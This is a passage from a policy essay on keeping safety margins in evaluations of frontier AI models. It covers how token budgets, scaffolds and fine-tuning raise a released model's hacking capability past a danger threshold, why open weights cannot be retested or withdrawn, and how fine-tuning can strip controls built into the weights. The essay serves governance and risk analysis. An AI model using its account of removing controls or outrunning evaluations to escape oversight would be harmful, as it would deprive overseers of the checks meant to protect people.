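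Developers can also train the model further, as an attacker might. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing it, as described in the section on biological weapons. The third option is for developers to act at a lower score than the one they consider dangerous. This safety margin leaves room for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

In California, large frontier developers must publish how they set their capability thresholds. They must also explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, but the law leaves that decision to them. These duties apply only to developers above the compute threshold, so a small model with an excellent scaffold could reach a dangerous level of capability without the law requiring anyone to test it.

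### How a model loses its margin

Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it could complete eight-hour hacking tasks 80% of the time. To leave a fourfold safety margin, it will release only models with a time horizon below two hours. It tests a new model with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, finds a horizon of 40 minutes and publishes the weights.

| What changes | Time horizon | Distance below the danger level |
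|---|---|---|
| Developer's test, 2.5 million tokens | 40 minutes | 12 times |
| Users spend 50 million tokens | 4 hours | 2 times |
| Someone writes a better scaffold | 6 hours | 1.3 times |
| Someone fine-tunes the model on its successes | 9 hours | Passed |

AISI measured the first two horizons for one recent model. I made up the danger level and assumed that the scaffold and the fine-tuning each multiply the horizon by 1.5.

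Most of the margin disappears when the token budget grows, but the model already had that extra ability when it was released. If the developer had tested it with 50 million tokens, it would have failed the two-hour rule. A model that just passed the rule at the larger budget would reach only 4.5 hours after the same two improvements. The margin of four was therefore reasonable, but the developer tested the model with too few tokens.

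The right size for a margin also depends on how long it has to last:

margin needed = (gain per year)^(years until the developer can act again)

A company that sells access through an interface can retest its model every three months. If enhancements bring a compute-equivalent gain of 3 per year, Anthropic's informal estimate, the company needs a safety margin of a factor of about 1.3. At the tenfold yearly rate that Lifland and colleagues calculated, it needs 1.8. Open weights that people may use for three years need margins of 27 at the first rate and 1,000 at the second. Both rates are little better than guesses, but at either one, open weights need a much larger margin.

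If a retest goes badly, the company can cap token budgets, check who its customers are or withdraw the model. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling inference, and found that 15 of them rely on technology already in commercial use. But none was adequate against a well-equipped state running the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove any controls built into the weights. (Ansari assigned these ratings alone, though a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five.)

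A developer that has published its weights can't do any of this. It can warn people and release a safer successor, but the old copies keep working. EU rules require developers of systemic-risk models to keep assessing them throughout their lifecycle, so a developer of an open-weight model may find a danger that nobody can remove. The same is true of a closed model once someone steals its weights.

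### The relative lead and the fixed danger

People who expect defenders to stay ahead point out that enhancements help frontier models too. AISI found that newer models gain more from larger inference budgets than older ones do, so the same techniques can widen the gap between frontier and weaker models. On this view, it matters less that a free model can find a given software flaw in July if defenders had a model that could find it in January and have a better one by then.

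According to the fixed-danger argument, a model's danger depends on the harm it can help cause. If a model provides enough help for a small group to make a known weapon, it is dangerous whether it is the best in the world or the fiftieth best, because a better model elsewhere doesn't change what this one can do.

Existing laws combine relative and fixed standards. The EU's systemic-risk class covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which the Commission says is not a fixed level. In principle, a model could therefore leave the class without changing, because others improved. California will review its definitions every year to keep up with the frontier, but it defines a catastrophic risk in fixed terms, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Its legislators also wrote that models behind the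 frontier may pose such risks in future, and that California may then need another law.

Whether the relative lead protects anyone depends first on time. If the clock starts when a frontier model reaches a dangerous level, then

unprotected period = time to build the defence − time until weaker models catch up

AISI estimated that open models trail by four to seven months in hacking. If the lag is six months, a software company that needs three months to find and fix flaws in its software has three months to spare. A defence that takes three years to build, such as a new vaccine and the factories to make it, would leave people unprotected for 30 months. Good forecasts could shorten that period by giving people a reason to start earlier.

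The defence must also reach everyone at risk. A repair to a browser protects only the people who install it, and a hospital may own equipment that is no longer updated. Defenders also need access to the better model and enough staff to act on what it finds. Finally, defence has to be able to prevent the harm or undo it afterwards, which is possible for files with a backup but not for deaths.

The fixed-danger argument holds only if the level of help is enough for an attack, which it isn't if the attacker still lacks the materials or the laboratory skill. The danger level must also stay the same, and for hacking it often won't. If developers repair every flaw that January's best model can find, a free model of the same ability will find much less to attack in July. Defenders have no such quick repair in biology, since a better model doesn't make anyone immune to a disease.

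I therefore find the relative-lead argument more convincing for attacks on well-maintained software, and the fixed-danger argument more convincing for biological weapons. Neglected software is closer to the biological case. For harms like these, a developer about to release weights learns little from knowing that better models exist. It needs to know what its own model could do with the best scaffold, further training and a large budget, and how much those are likely to improve while people are still using the model.
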